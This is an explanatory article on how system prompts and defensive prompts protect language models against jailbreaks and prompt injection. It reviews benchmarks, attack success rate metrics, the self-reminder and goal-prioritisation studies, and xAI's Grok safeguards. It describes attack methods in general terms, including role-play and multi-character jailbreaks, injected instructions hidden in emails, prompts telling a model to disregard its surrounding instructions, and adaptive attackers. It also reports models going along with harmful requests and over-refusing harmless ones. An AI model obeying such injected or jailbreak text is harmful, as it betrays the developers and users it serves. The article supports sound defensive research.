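# How well system prompts protect language models against jailbreaks and prompt injection

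## What a system prompt is and how its protection is measured

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a conversation with a large language model, expecting the model to treat it as standing instructions. It usually sets a role and tone, lists the tools the model may call, and gives rules. Many developers include safety rules, such as subjects to refuse or data to keep private. Some also add a defensive prompt, an instruction meant specifically to resist attacks, which may be placed in the system prompt or around the user's message or text from outside sources. Anyone who can deploy a model can write a defensive prompt in a few minutes without retraining the model, and researchers often use one as a simple baseline against which to compare a new defence.

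Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. It can look up orders in a database and read incoming email. In the system prompt, the shop tells the agent to help customers with their orders and never to reveal other customers' records.

### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the shop's rule, the customer's question and the database's answer as one sequence of tokens, the short numbered pieces of text that it processes. To build this sequence, software adds a header to each message naming its role, and markers showing where the message opens and where its content starts and stops. It then cuts the resulting text into tokens. OpenAI's guide to harmony, the input format of its openly available gpt-oss models, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Labels differ between formats. Harmony puts the text that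 most people call the system prompt in the developer message, and uses the system message for settings such as the current date and how much effort the model should spend on reasoning.

The model uses this sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. The shop's rule affects the reply only through that computation. It makes a refusal more likely when a customer asks about a neighbour's order, but nothing afterwards checks the reply against the rule. By contrast, a database permission that limits the agent to the logged-in customer's records prevents it from revealing the neighbour's order even if it ignores its instructions entirely. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, whoever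 sent it.

Role markers carry information that developers train models to use, and researchers can partly measure how much weight the markers have inside the model. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role markers. Because the wording was the same under every marker, the probes could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The passages in which the model reasons to itself scored 85% on average as "reasoning" with correct markers and 83% with all markers removed. The score was 85% again when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text, so the style of the writing had outweighed its label.

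That detailed study used one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in others. A probe also shows what information a classifier can extract from a model, and the model may not rely on that information. But the probe scores did track behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. For the shop, this means that the label on its rule gives the rule less authority than the format suggests.

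### Who attacks whom

The shop's agent can receive text from the shop, the customer, and outsiders whose emails or web pages it reads. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer or deployer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, someone supplies text meant to replace the instructions the model was given. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in material the model reads, as when a stranger emails the shop and hides an instruction to the agent in the message.

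Researchers define "prompt injection" differently. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for attacks in which a third party turns the system against its own user, which excludes direct injection. Under the wider definition, prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. For example, a customer who types text meant to cancel the shop's rule is using an injection method, but the purpose, getting a neighbour's address, makes it a jailbreak as well.

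Wallace and colleagues describe jailbreaks as attempts to escape safety behaviour trained into the model, and note that such attempts often don't contradict the model's earlier instructions. A system prompt that forbids help with weapons therefore repeats something that training already discourages, and may contribute little to a refusal. The shop's rule about records depends much more on the prompt. Training may have given the model a general caution about private data, but only the prompt specifies what this shop forbids.

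The instruction hierarchy is the rule that system instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text returned by tools. When a lower instruction contradicts a higher one, the model should ignore the lower one, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the priority rule formally and adds a developer level between system and user. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the highest. At each step, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty. Otherwise, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ and the lower instruction is ignored. In the shop example, the shop's rule removes every reply that contains another customer's records. A request to answer in Spanish narrows the remaining set, and the model should follow it. A request for the neighbour's order would leave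 no replies, so it has no effect.

All of this describes intended behaviour. When a model follows a lower-ranked instruction over a higher-ranked one, the failure is called an instruction override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an OpenAI essay on the company's published rules for model behaviour, acknowledges that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect those rules, which include the ranking of instructions. Developers can train a model to follow the hierarchy more closely, but this changes the model rather than the prompt.

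### Attack success rate

The usual measure of protection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, write it as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, and f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to xᵢ. The judge c returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

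Suppose 40 of 100 attacks on the shop's agent succeed without a defensive prompt and 20 succeed with one. The success rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, or by half in relative terms. A drop from 4% to 2% also halves the rate, but is only 2 points. A drop from 90% to 70% is 20 points but only 22% in relative terms, and most attacks still succeed. Since "the prompt halved successful attacks" describes both of the first two cases, readers need the rates with and without the prompt.

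A system prompt that lowers the success rate of a single try gives less protection against repeated tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over fifty tries, a 4% success rate per try gives the attacker an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, and a 2% rate gives a 64% chance. Halving the rate per try therefore reduces this attacker's chance of success by only about a quarter.

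Figures from different papers are rarely comparable, partly because the papers allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta. One method scored 89%, counting a request as a success if any of 392 responses was harmful. The other scored 31%, with a single response per request. A request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries. In their own test on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the researchers repeated plain harmful requests without a jailbreak, and 83% of them succeeded at least once in 50 tries at a high setting of randomness. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, also over about 50 tries. The two studies used different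 judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but the results give little evidence that the jailbreak worked better than repeating the plain request.

Judge errors also distort the measured success rate. If the true success rate is α, the judge reports an average rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes it labels correctly and FPR is the share of failures it labels as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case with two systems whose true rate is 50% each, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other, a gap of 14 points between two equally safe systems. These figures imply that it labels 90% of successes correctly and 30% of failures as successes on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second.

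The lists of attacks differ too, and some contain requests that no model needs to refuse. The same researchers checked the ten requests about political activity in one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests against OpenAI's usage policy, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly fine. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much text a model may generate before its reply is scored could by itself shift the success rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not used a standard length. The models tested also differ from paper to paper, as does the training their developers gave them.

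An informative test of a defensive prompt compares the same model with and without it, using the same attacks, judge and number of tries. Across papers, comparing the direction of an effect is safer than comparing its size.

### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and over-refusal

A static attack comes from a fixed list written without knowledge of the defence being tested. In an adaptive attack, a person or program revises the attempt based on how the defended model responds. Nasr and colleagues make the normal assumption in computer security that the attacker knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. Their automated attackers repeatedly generate candidate attacks, test them on the model and use the results to produce better ones. Some attackers need access to the model's internal parameters, while others, including humans, need only its replies.

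A low attack success rate on a static list may mean that the prompt protects the model, or only that the list lacks the wording that would get past it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. An adaptive attacker can start from the static list and add to it, so a static result gives a lower bound on the success rate an attacker can achieve on the same tasks. No finite test gives the upper bound, which people who deploy models would like to know.

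A defence can also reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, and a defence that causes a lot of it makes the product less useful. Wallace and colleagues observe that a model could block prompt injection by never following lower-ranked instructions, but the shop's agent would then ignore its customers. Guo and colleagues test for over-refusal by changing the higher-ranked instruction so that it no longer conflicts with the lower-ranked one. For example, the system prompt might state that a certain password is not confidential. Refusing to give it to a user who asks then counts as a failure, so a model that has merely learned to refuse whenever a password comes up will do badly.

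### HarmBench and AgentDojo

HarmBench is one of two test sets that recur in this research. Mazeika and colleagues built it to replace at least nine incompatible ways of testing. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, in seven categories that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. Of the text behaviours, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 come with a passage of context that makes the request too specific for a search engine to answer. The designers fixed the reply length at 512 tokens and set aside 410 behaviours that nobody may use to tune an attack or a defence. For most behaviours, the judge is a language model trained to approximate human verdicts. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026), it agrees with people about as well as GPT-4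 does. HarmBench covers jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and its requests are mostly for things that a model's training already discourages.

In AgentDojo, the attack comes through the model's tools rather than from the user. It simulates four settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and pairs each ordinary user task with each attacker goal in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 cases. Slack adds 105, travel 140 and banking 144, for a total of 629 cases built on 97 user tasks. The injected text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email.

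A short program, rather than a language model, judges the outcome by inspecting the simulated environment after the agent has finished and checking, for instance, whether money has left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack a model acting as judge. They report three numbers: the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks, the share of attacked cases in which it still solves the task without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. The first two show when a defence works by making the agent useless.

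The third number can make weak models look safer than they are, because they may fall for an injection and then fail at the attacker's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request and check whether it can complete it. AgentDojo had 629 combinations in its first version and over 900 by that paper's count, so figures from different years may not rest on the same cases. AgentDojo is still widely used. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, tested 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings.

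## The ChatGPT self-reminder experiment and its use as a baseline

Much of the research on defensive prompts against jailbreaks refers back to an experiment by Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023). In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, they put 39 words of instruction around each user message, and the attack success rate on ChatGPT fell from 67.21% to 19.34%. Other researchers have since tested similar reminders on other models and against other attacks, usually as a baseline for a newer defence. The reminders stopped most attacks in some of those tests and very few in others.

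### How the reminder works

Before the user's message, the developer adds text telling ChatGPT to be responsible, to avoid harmful or misleading content, and to answer the query in a responsible way. The developer repeats the first two points after the message, just before the model starts its reply.

Xie and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology, which describes how people use notes and cues to keep to an intended behaviour. They had also noticed that many jailbreaks assign ChatGPT a mode or character free of the usual rules, as 57 of the 58 in their test set did. They reasoned that if a user can change the model's behaviour by describing a mode, a developer can describe a responsible mode outside the user's message and make the model harder to divert. The comparison with human memory is only an analogy. The experiment measured the model's replies, and the researchers leave open how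 the reminder affects its reasoning.

### The attacks and the judging

The attacks came from Jailbreak Chat, a public website where people shared jailbreak prompts. Of its 76 prompts, the researchers dropped two that needed editing by hand for each task and 16 that had succeeded no more than 20% of the time against ChatGPT without a defence. They combined the remaining 58 with ten harmful requests to make 580 attacks. Five of the requests asked for misinformation, such as a claim that a bank was about to fail. The other five, which the researchers called toxic, included requests for a phishing email and a blackmail letter.

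This filter raised the undefended success rate, which would have been between 53% and 57% instead of 67% if the 16 weak prompts had stayed in. The filter also selected prompts only by whether they worked on ChatGPT, which may partly explain why other models did better on the same list.

The researchers ran every attack five times on each model, which produced too many replies to read, so they used two automatic checks. For the first, they added a request that the model begin its answer with a particular word, and counted the attack as successful if it did. For the second, they asked ChatGPT whether the reply contained the harmful content. If the two checks disagreed, a person decided.

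The *Supplementary Information for “Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder”*, which accompanied an earlier version of the article, reports how well the two checks worked. The team hand-labelled 200 replies generated with the reminder and 200 generated without it. The checks agreed about 90% of the time, and when they agreed, they were right in more than 98% of cases.

The added request for an opening word may have affected the result slightly. On a sample of the attacks, the reminder cut the success rate by 49 points with the request (from 68.9% to 19.6%) and by 44 points without it (from 65.7% to 22.0%). Xie and colleagues consider the difference insignificant, but if it is real, the published result overstates the reminder's effect by a few points.

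### How much the reminder helped

On ChatGPT, the reminder cut the success rate by 48 percentage points, or 71% in relative terms. The reduction is less impressive against an attacker who has the list of 58 prompts, because only one has to work. Trying them all on one request would have turned up about 39 that worked without the reminder and about 11 that worked with it. Even for the blackmail letter, where the reminder protected best, about five still worked.

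Misinformation was harder to stop than toxic content. The reminder cut the success rate of attacks asking for misinformation from 80% to 24%, and of attacks asking for toxic content from 54% to 14%. The relative reductions are close (70% and 74%), so misinformation's higher success rate with the reminder mostly reflects its higher rate without it. Xie and colleagues suggest that toxic requests contain words with obviously bad intent, such as "blackmail", and that the model's safety training may have covered them more thoroughly.

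The same text had very different effects on different models. It lowered the attack success rate from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4 and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama 2 13B Chat. On Vicuna 13B, an open model whose developers had put little emphasis on safety in training, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. The researchers conclude that a reminder can only remind a model of values it has already learned. If so, training provides much of the protection that seems, from the headline figure, to come from the prompt. But Vicuna was also a generally weaker model than ChatGPT, and it may have been worse at following instructions. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

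In a smaller test on private data, the researchers tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the bankrupt company's email. For the 100 addresses on Enron's own domain, the reminder cut the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak from 62.6% to 21.0%. The rate for a multi-step version, in which earlier messages led up to the request, fell only from 93.2% to 80.0%.

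The team also wrote two attacks on the reminder itself that told the model to disregard the surrounding instructions. They report that the defence was "generally robust" to these attacks, and that the attacks' wording affected the results. The test is weak because, although the researchers knew the defence when they wrote the attacks, they didn't revise them after seeing the model's replies, as an adaptive attacker would.

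### Ordinary tasks, placement and tone

To see whether the reminder made ChatGPT less useful, Xie and colleagues ran 12 standard language tests, including translation, summarising and judging whether a film review is positive. Scores on eight of the tests changed by less than one point. The largest gain was 2.8 points, on deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The largest loss was 3.9 points, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ChatGPT tended to explain its answers more with the reminder, and they think this sometimes led it to choose the cautious option, "neither".

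None of these tests includes questions that resemble harmful requests, so a model could refuse many legitimate questions and still score well. The supplement has a few more borderline examples, such as how to buy a gun legally in California. ChatGPT still answered these with the reminder in place, but it added more warnings and more statements about its responsibilities as an AI. There are too few examples to estimate how often it would refuse such questions.

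The researchers also tested each half of the reminder alone. Neither half worked as well as the full reminder, and the text before the message worked better than the text after it. They suggest that training prompts often define the model's role at the start, which would give more weight to an instruction there. They attribute the full reminder's advantage to its placement around the message, but it also contains more text and makes its point twice. Without a version that puts both halves before the message, it is unclear whether position or repetition made the difference.

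Tone mattered a little. The researchers wrote versions that reminded, warned and praised the model, and all three reduced attacks, with praise slightly ahead.

The researchers then used language models to search for better wording. ChatGPT wrote five alternative reminders, all of which lowered the attack success rate. GPT-4 then revised these and the handwritten version over up to ten rounds. In each round, it received five attacks that had got past the current reminder, listed possible reasons, and rewrote the reminder. These attacks came from a separate set of 370, so none of the 580 test attacks were used in the revisions. The best version reads much like the original but clearly reduced the success rate further. The familiar figure of 19.34% was measured with the original handwritten reminder, before these revisions.

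### A stronger prompt on the same models

The most detailed retest of the self-reminder is in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a different prompt. The researchers argue that jailbreaks succeed because a model has two goals, helping the user and staying safe, and hasn't learned which takes priority. The self-reminder stresses safety but doesn't rank it against helpfulness.

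Their prompt has three parts:

- It states that safety always comes before helpfulness. The model should refuse if an answer could be harmful, and otherwise answer thoroughly.
- It gives two worked examples. In one the model answers a question about getting good grades, and in the other it refuses a dangerous request.
- It asks the model to write a short note on whether answering would break the priority rule before it writes the answer. A developer can hide this note from the user.

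The researchers combined each of 50 jailbreaks with each of 20 harmful questions to make 1,000 attacks. Most of the jailbreaks were written prompts, including ten that a program generated from human ones. The other 11 used garbled or encoded text, text that a program optimised against a model's internal parameters, or a combination of methods. A small classifier with about 96% accuracy labelled the replies.

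| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The reminder reduced successful attacks on every model here, and the pattern matches the original experiment fairly well. It removed about a fifth of successful attacks on Vicuna 13B in both studies. On GPT-4 it removed 77% in the first study and 85% in the second, and on ChatGPT it removed 71% and 58%. The absolute success rates agree much less. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4, but attacks on it without a defence succeeded 20% of the time in one study and 48% in the other.

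The Vicuna results suggest that a prompt can do more than recall values learned in training. Goal prioritisation lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna 13B from 64.5% to 20.8%, so the lack of safety training can't fully explain why the reminder did so little for that model. Vicuna did learn from conversations that people had posted online, however, and may have picked up some refusals from them. Zhang and colleagues think the ability to follow instructions matters most, and point out that their prompt worked much better on the two larger Vicuna models than on the smallest. Still, the models with more safety training ended at 2.5% to 3.6%, while the best Vicuna ended at 19.2%, so the prompt's text and the model's training both contributed.

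The gap between 28.1% and 3.6% on ChatGPT comes more from differences in the two prompts' instructions and examples than from their phrasing. When the researchers removed the worked examples from their prompt, the success rate rose from 3.6% to 10.8%. When they kept the examples and removed the note, it rose to 10.5%. They didn't test the prompt with both removed, so the effect of the priority rule alone is unknown. Rephrasing the instruction or replacing an example made little difference. Across seven versions of the prompt, the success rate on ChatGPT averaged 4.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

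The reminder's effect also depended on the type of jailbreak. It cut the success rate from 93.8% to 37.5% for prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a single character, but only from 87.1% to 65.7% for prompts that asked for several characters at once, usually a good one and a bad one. Goal prioritisation cut the success rate to 5% or less for both types.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a second set of 3,255 attacks, mostly role-play, that covered more kinds of harm. On ChatGPT the success rate was 46.0% with no defence, 31.3% with the reminder and 2.2% with goal prioritisation. The reminder had cut successful attacks by 58% in the first set but by only 32% in the second. Changing the attacks and the judge, while keeping the same model and reminder, almost halved the apparent benefit.

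Model updates had effects as large as the prompts did. Between the June 2023 and January 2024 versions of GPT-4, the success rate of the first attack set without the reminder fell from 48.3% to 11.9%. The reminder lowered the rate by 41 percentage points on the older version and by less than 10 on the newer one, because OpenAI's changes to the model already blocked most of the attacks that the reminder used to stop. The models in all of these tests are small or several generations behind the leading models of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to how much a reminder would help today.

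The stronger prompt lowered the models' scores on harmless questions. On one set of 80, GPT-4 compared ChatGPT's answers with those of an older model and preferred ChatGPT's 96.3% of the time with no defence, 90.0% with the reminder and 87.5% with goal prioritisation. Vicuna 7B's score dropped from 72.5% to 50.0% with goal prioritisation. Shorter answers may explain part of the drop, since GPT-4 may favour longer ones.

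When the team could retrain a model, they got a similar reduction with a much shorter prompt. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on examples in which the instruction sometimes prioritized safety and sometimes helpfulness, so the correct response depended on the instruction. Attacks on this model succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 71.0% after fine-tuning on harmless conversations only and 20.3% after fine-tuning that added refusals of jailbreaks. This model's answers to harmless questions stayed about as good as before, so the researchers recommend training where possible.

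### The reminder beside other kinds of defence

The reminder did far worse in a larger comparison by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024). *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, also known as JailbreakRadar, tested 16 jailbreak methods against eight defences on up to eight models. The reminder lowered each method's success rate by 2 to 9 percentage points, and the average from about 49% to about 43%.

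The reminder did little against automated methods. It lowered the success rate of one program that searches for effective prompts from 85% to 78%, and that of another from 70% to 61%. It did no better against human-written prompts. The success rates of three prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the website Xie and colleagues had used, fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points.

Averaging over models explains only part of this. The three human-written prompts almost never worked on Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, so the reminder had little to improve there. But one of the prompts succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. If the reminder had removed 71% of those successes, as in the first experiment, the average over eight models would have fallen by about 9 percentage points even if the other seven hadn't changed, but it fell by only 6. The average also fell by less than this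 calculation predicts for the other two prompts. Unless the reminder made other models more vulnerable, it protected GPT-3.5 less well than in the first experiment, possibly because of a newer version of the model or a different judge.

The choice of requests probably also played a part. Chu and colleagues used 160 questions in 16 categories that companies' usage policies forbid. Without any jailbreak, the models answered 41% of them, including 94% of those about failing to disclose the use of AI and 86% of those about political activity. An instruction to avoid harmful content is unlikely to stop a model from answering a question that it doesn't treat as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues' warning about requests that no model needs to refuse seems to apply here, since including such requests would make any defensive prompt look weak.

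The other defences in this comparison are outside the model, and most of them screen the text going in. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier that tries to recognise attacks, reduced nearly all of the human-written prompts, and the automated attacks that start from human-written ones, to zero. The reminder came nowhere near that. But for attacks without such a recognisable starting text, the two were almost equal:

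| Attack | No defence | Self-reminder | Prompt-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 62% | 54% | 55% |
| PAIR | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| TAP | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| COLD | 45% | 38% | 39% |

The classifier was much better than the 39-word prompt at stopping attacks that resembled known ones, but no better at stopping others. With all eight defences running together, DrAttack still succeeded 34% of the time.

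The reminder looks strong again in Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which attacked seven small open models and tested four defences on two of them, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's reminder reduced the attack success rate from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on Llama, the largest reduction across the two models. A filter that blocks suspicious keywords left Mistral at 35%. Having the model paraphrase each message before answering it worked as well as the reminder on Llama, but the rate on Mistral rose to 60%.

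These figures rest on only 20 prompts per model, with one reply to each. On Mistral, the reminder reduced successes from ten to two, but two successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 30%. The judge was also unreliable. It counted any reply of at least 50 characters as a success unless the reply contained a set refusal phrase. In the wider study it missed at least 80 refusals, 49 of them from Llama 3.1, because they contained curly apostrophes instead of straight ones. If the reminder led models to refuse in more standard phrases, some of the measured improvement is only a change in how they worded refusals. Niloy and Rahaman call their defence results provisional.

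### Why defensive prompts became a baseline

By the time of these comparisons, researchers were using the reminder mainly as a baseline. It suits that role because it needs no training and no access to the model's parameters, so anyone who can send text to a model can test it, even on commercial models that outsiders can't modify. It also adds only a few dozen tokens to each request. Niloy and Rahaman measured no consistent delay from their version, whereas paraphrasing raised the average time per message on Mistral from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds. Zhang and colleagues mention that another defence, in which the model checks and rewinds its own output, makes replies take four times as long.

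A prompt is also easy to reproduce. The 1,000-attack comparison could use the reminder as printed, without the training data, settings and hardware needed to rebuild a fine-tuned model.

A baseline also shows how much a more demanding method adds. Goal prioritisation lowered the success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat by 18.5 points compared with no defence, but by 2.3 points compared with the reminder. A developer choosing a defence for that model needs the second figure because the reminder is so easy to add. If a method requires retraining, a second model or slower replies and still can't beat a paragraph of text, few developers would have a reason to use it. OpenAI's researchers have also used a system message as a baseline for training.

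### How a weak comparison misleads

A baseline only serves this purpose if someone has made a reasonable effort to improve it. Authors have an incentive to tune their own method and leave the baseline alone. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their prompt for the Llama models, which had trouble with the default text, and reported results for seven versions of it on two other models, but they tested only one version of the reminder. Xie and colleagues had found that automatic revision improved the reminder, so testing an untuned copy underestimates what a short instruction can do. A fairer test would tune both prompts equally. It would also give the reminder two worked examples and a note before the answer, to see whether ranking the goals adds anything beyond those.

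*Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists the reminder among earlier studies and takes the tuning further by using optimisation to produce the defensive text. A separate question is how well such text works against an attacker who also optimises.

The 2026 comparison has the opposite problem. It replaced the original reminder with one that told the model to refuse harmful requests whatever the framing, persona, encoding or hypothetical context, and the 20 test attacks consisted of personas and encodings. A prompt will probably work better against attacks it names than against those it doesn't. The 40-point reduction is not a replication of the 2023 result, because the two studies tested different prompts under the same label, "self-reminder".

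Static attack lists make both the baseline and the new method look safer than they are. Public jailbreaks become less effective as developers train models against them. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the three popular human-written prompts succeeded between 0% and 2% of the time on Llama 3 with no defence, so any defensive prompt would have looked nearly perfect against them. The attacks on a list can also suit one kind of model and not another. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* that one automated attack succeeded 6.5% of the time on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and 76.5% of the time after they adapted it to that kind of model.

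Researchers who propose defensive prompts have made some effort to test them beyond fixed lists of attacks. Zhang and colleagues wrote four attack texts aimed at their own prompt, and the success rate on ChatGPT rose from 3.6% to 7.8%. That is still low, but only four texts were enough to double it. An attacker who keeps revising would probably do better, and the prompt that does better on a fixed list may not do better against such an attacker.

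A comparison that reports only attack success doesn't show whether a defence makes models refuse more harmless requests. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Niloy and Rahaman report how often models refused harmless requests with the reminder, although Niloy and Rahaman did test their other three defences on ten harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured refusals on 250 harmless questions written to sound dangerous. Their seven models refused 24% on average with no defence, 36% with goal prioritisation and 51% with the reminder. The reminder also let more attacks through than goal prioritisation on those models.

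## xAI's use of the system prompt as a safeguard in Grok

Grok is a family of language models that xAI offers to the public as a chatbot and to other companies through an API for use in their own software. In 2025, xAI used a defensive system prompt as one of the models' main safeguards. It released Grok 4 that July without a model card, the report in which developers usually describe a model's safety tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, xAI credits the system prompt with large reductions in harmful answers and successful attacks.

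### What xAI put in the prompt

According to xAI, earlier Grok models would help with serious crimes and could be hijacked by injected instructions. In addition to safety training, the company added a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks to Grok 4's system prompt. Under the policy, the model should decline requests that show clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm to others, such as violent crime, child sexual exploitation, fraud and hacking. The policy places extra emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons.

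xAI also runs input filters, which are separate models that reject some requests. They cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Hacking has no such filter. xAI judged the refusal policy sufficient there, because its models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a complete attack. For hacking requests, then, the protection came from training and the prompt alone.

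xAI says the prompt works because Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When the policy was in the prompt, xAI observed the model reasoning explicitly about it. The company concludes that this lets the model refuse far more harmful requests, and do so more precisely, only when the intent to harm is clear. xAI explains the effect of the jailbreak warning in the same way.

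The explanation is plausible. Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded about three times as often when Zhang and colleagues removed the safety note from their goal prioritisation prompt. A written policy also gives a model more specific instructions to reason about than the self-reminder, which asks it in general terms to be responsible.

### The Grok 4 results

xAI wrote requests for help with a range of crimes and translated them to make a set of several thousand in six languages. A second model judged whether Grok 4 had refused. The company then added jailbreaks to the same requests, either in the user's message or in the system message. The system-message test is relevant to the API, where the customer writes that message and may be the attacker.

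Through the API, Grok 4 answered 0% of requests without a jailbreak, 0% with user jailbreaks and 1% with system-message jailbreaks. On the web version, it answered 1% of requests with user jailbreaks.

xAI tested agents with AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks a model to use tools for malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. In the version without jailbreaks, the answer rate was 0.14, so the agent went along with about one in seven openly malicious requests. On AgentDojo, which tests attacks that arrive through the agent's tools, the attack success rate was 0.02.

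These numbers are low, except for AgentHarm, but they don't show how much the prompt contributed. xAI reports that the policy "greatly reduces" harmful answers and that the warning greatly reduces successful attacks, but its table has no results with either one removed. The published figures are consistent with Grok 4 answering half of the harmful requests without the prompt, which would mean the prompt made a large difference, or only 1%, which would mean training had already prevented nearly all harmful answers. In the card, xAI also doesn't say whether the input filters were running during the tests.

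The tests covered less than the card suggests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) states that the company's earlier refusal tests had mistakenly run only the English prompts. The AgentDojo figure also lacks the two numbers that Debenedetti and colleagues report with it, which would show whether the defended agent could still do its ordinary work.

### Later Grok models

The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the Grok 4 card, describes a more integrated use of the system prompt in a model for programming agents. Every system prompt starts with a fixed reminder of the safety policy, in training and testing as well as in deployment. xAI found that this prefix made the model less likely to invent policies while reasoning, and reduced the amount of training the model needed. xAI also trained the model to follow an instruction hierarchy that places the safety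 policy above the rest of the system prompt.

Because the model learned to refuse with the prefix in front of it, the effect of the prompt is harder to separate from the effect of the training. Deleting the prefix would show how much this model depends on it, but not how the same words would affect a model that had never trained with them.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes the same arrangement for a cheaper and faster model. The API adds a customer's own system message after the safety prefix, so the customer can impose further restrictions but can't simply leave out the policy.

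By November, xAI had shifted its emphasis to training. It tested Grok 4.1 with the production system prompt, but credited the model's resistance to attacks to safety training and said it carried out its refusal policy through training and input filters. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, still includes instructions in the company's "most basic safeguard" against malicious use, which is to train and instruct public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April 2026, lists no safety prompt. xAI trained that model on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, then used reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests, so the model still reasons about a policy without having to read it at the start of each conversation.

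The system prompt returned as one of several layers of safeguards in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026). It steers these models towards honesty, with special attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is also meant to prevent refusals of harmless or hypothetical questions.

The cards that report both agent tests give these results, as percentages:

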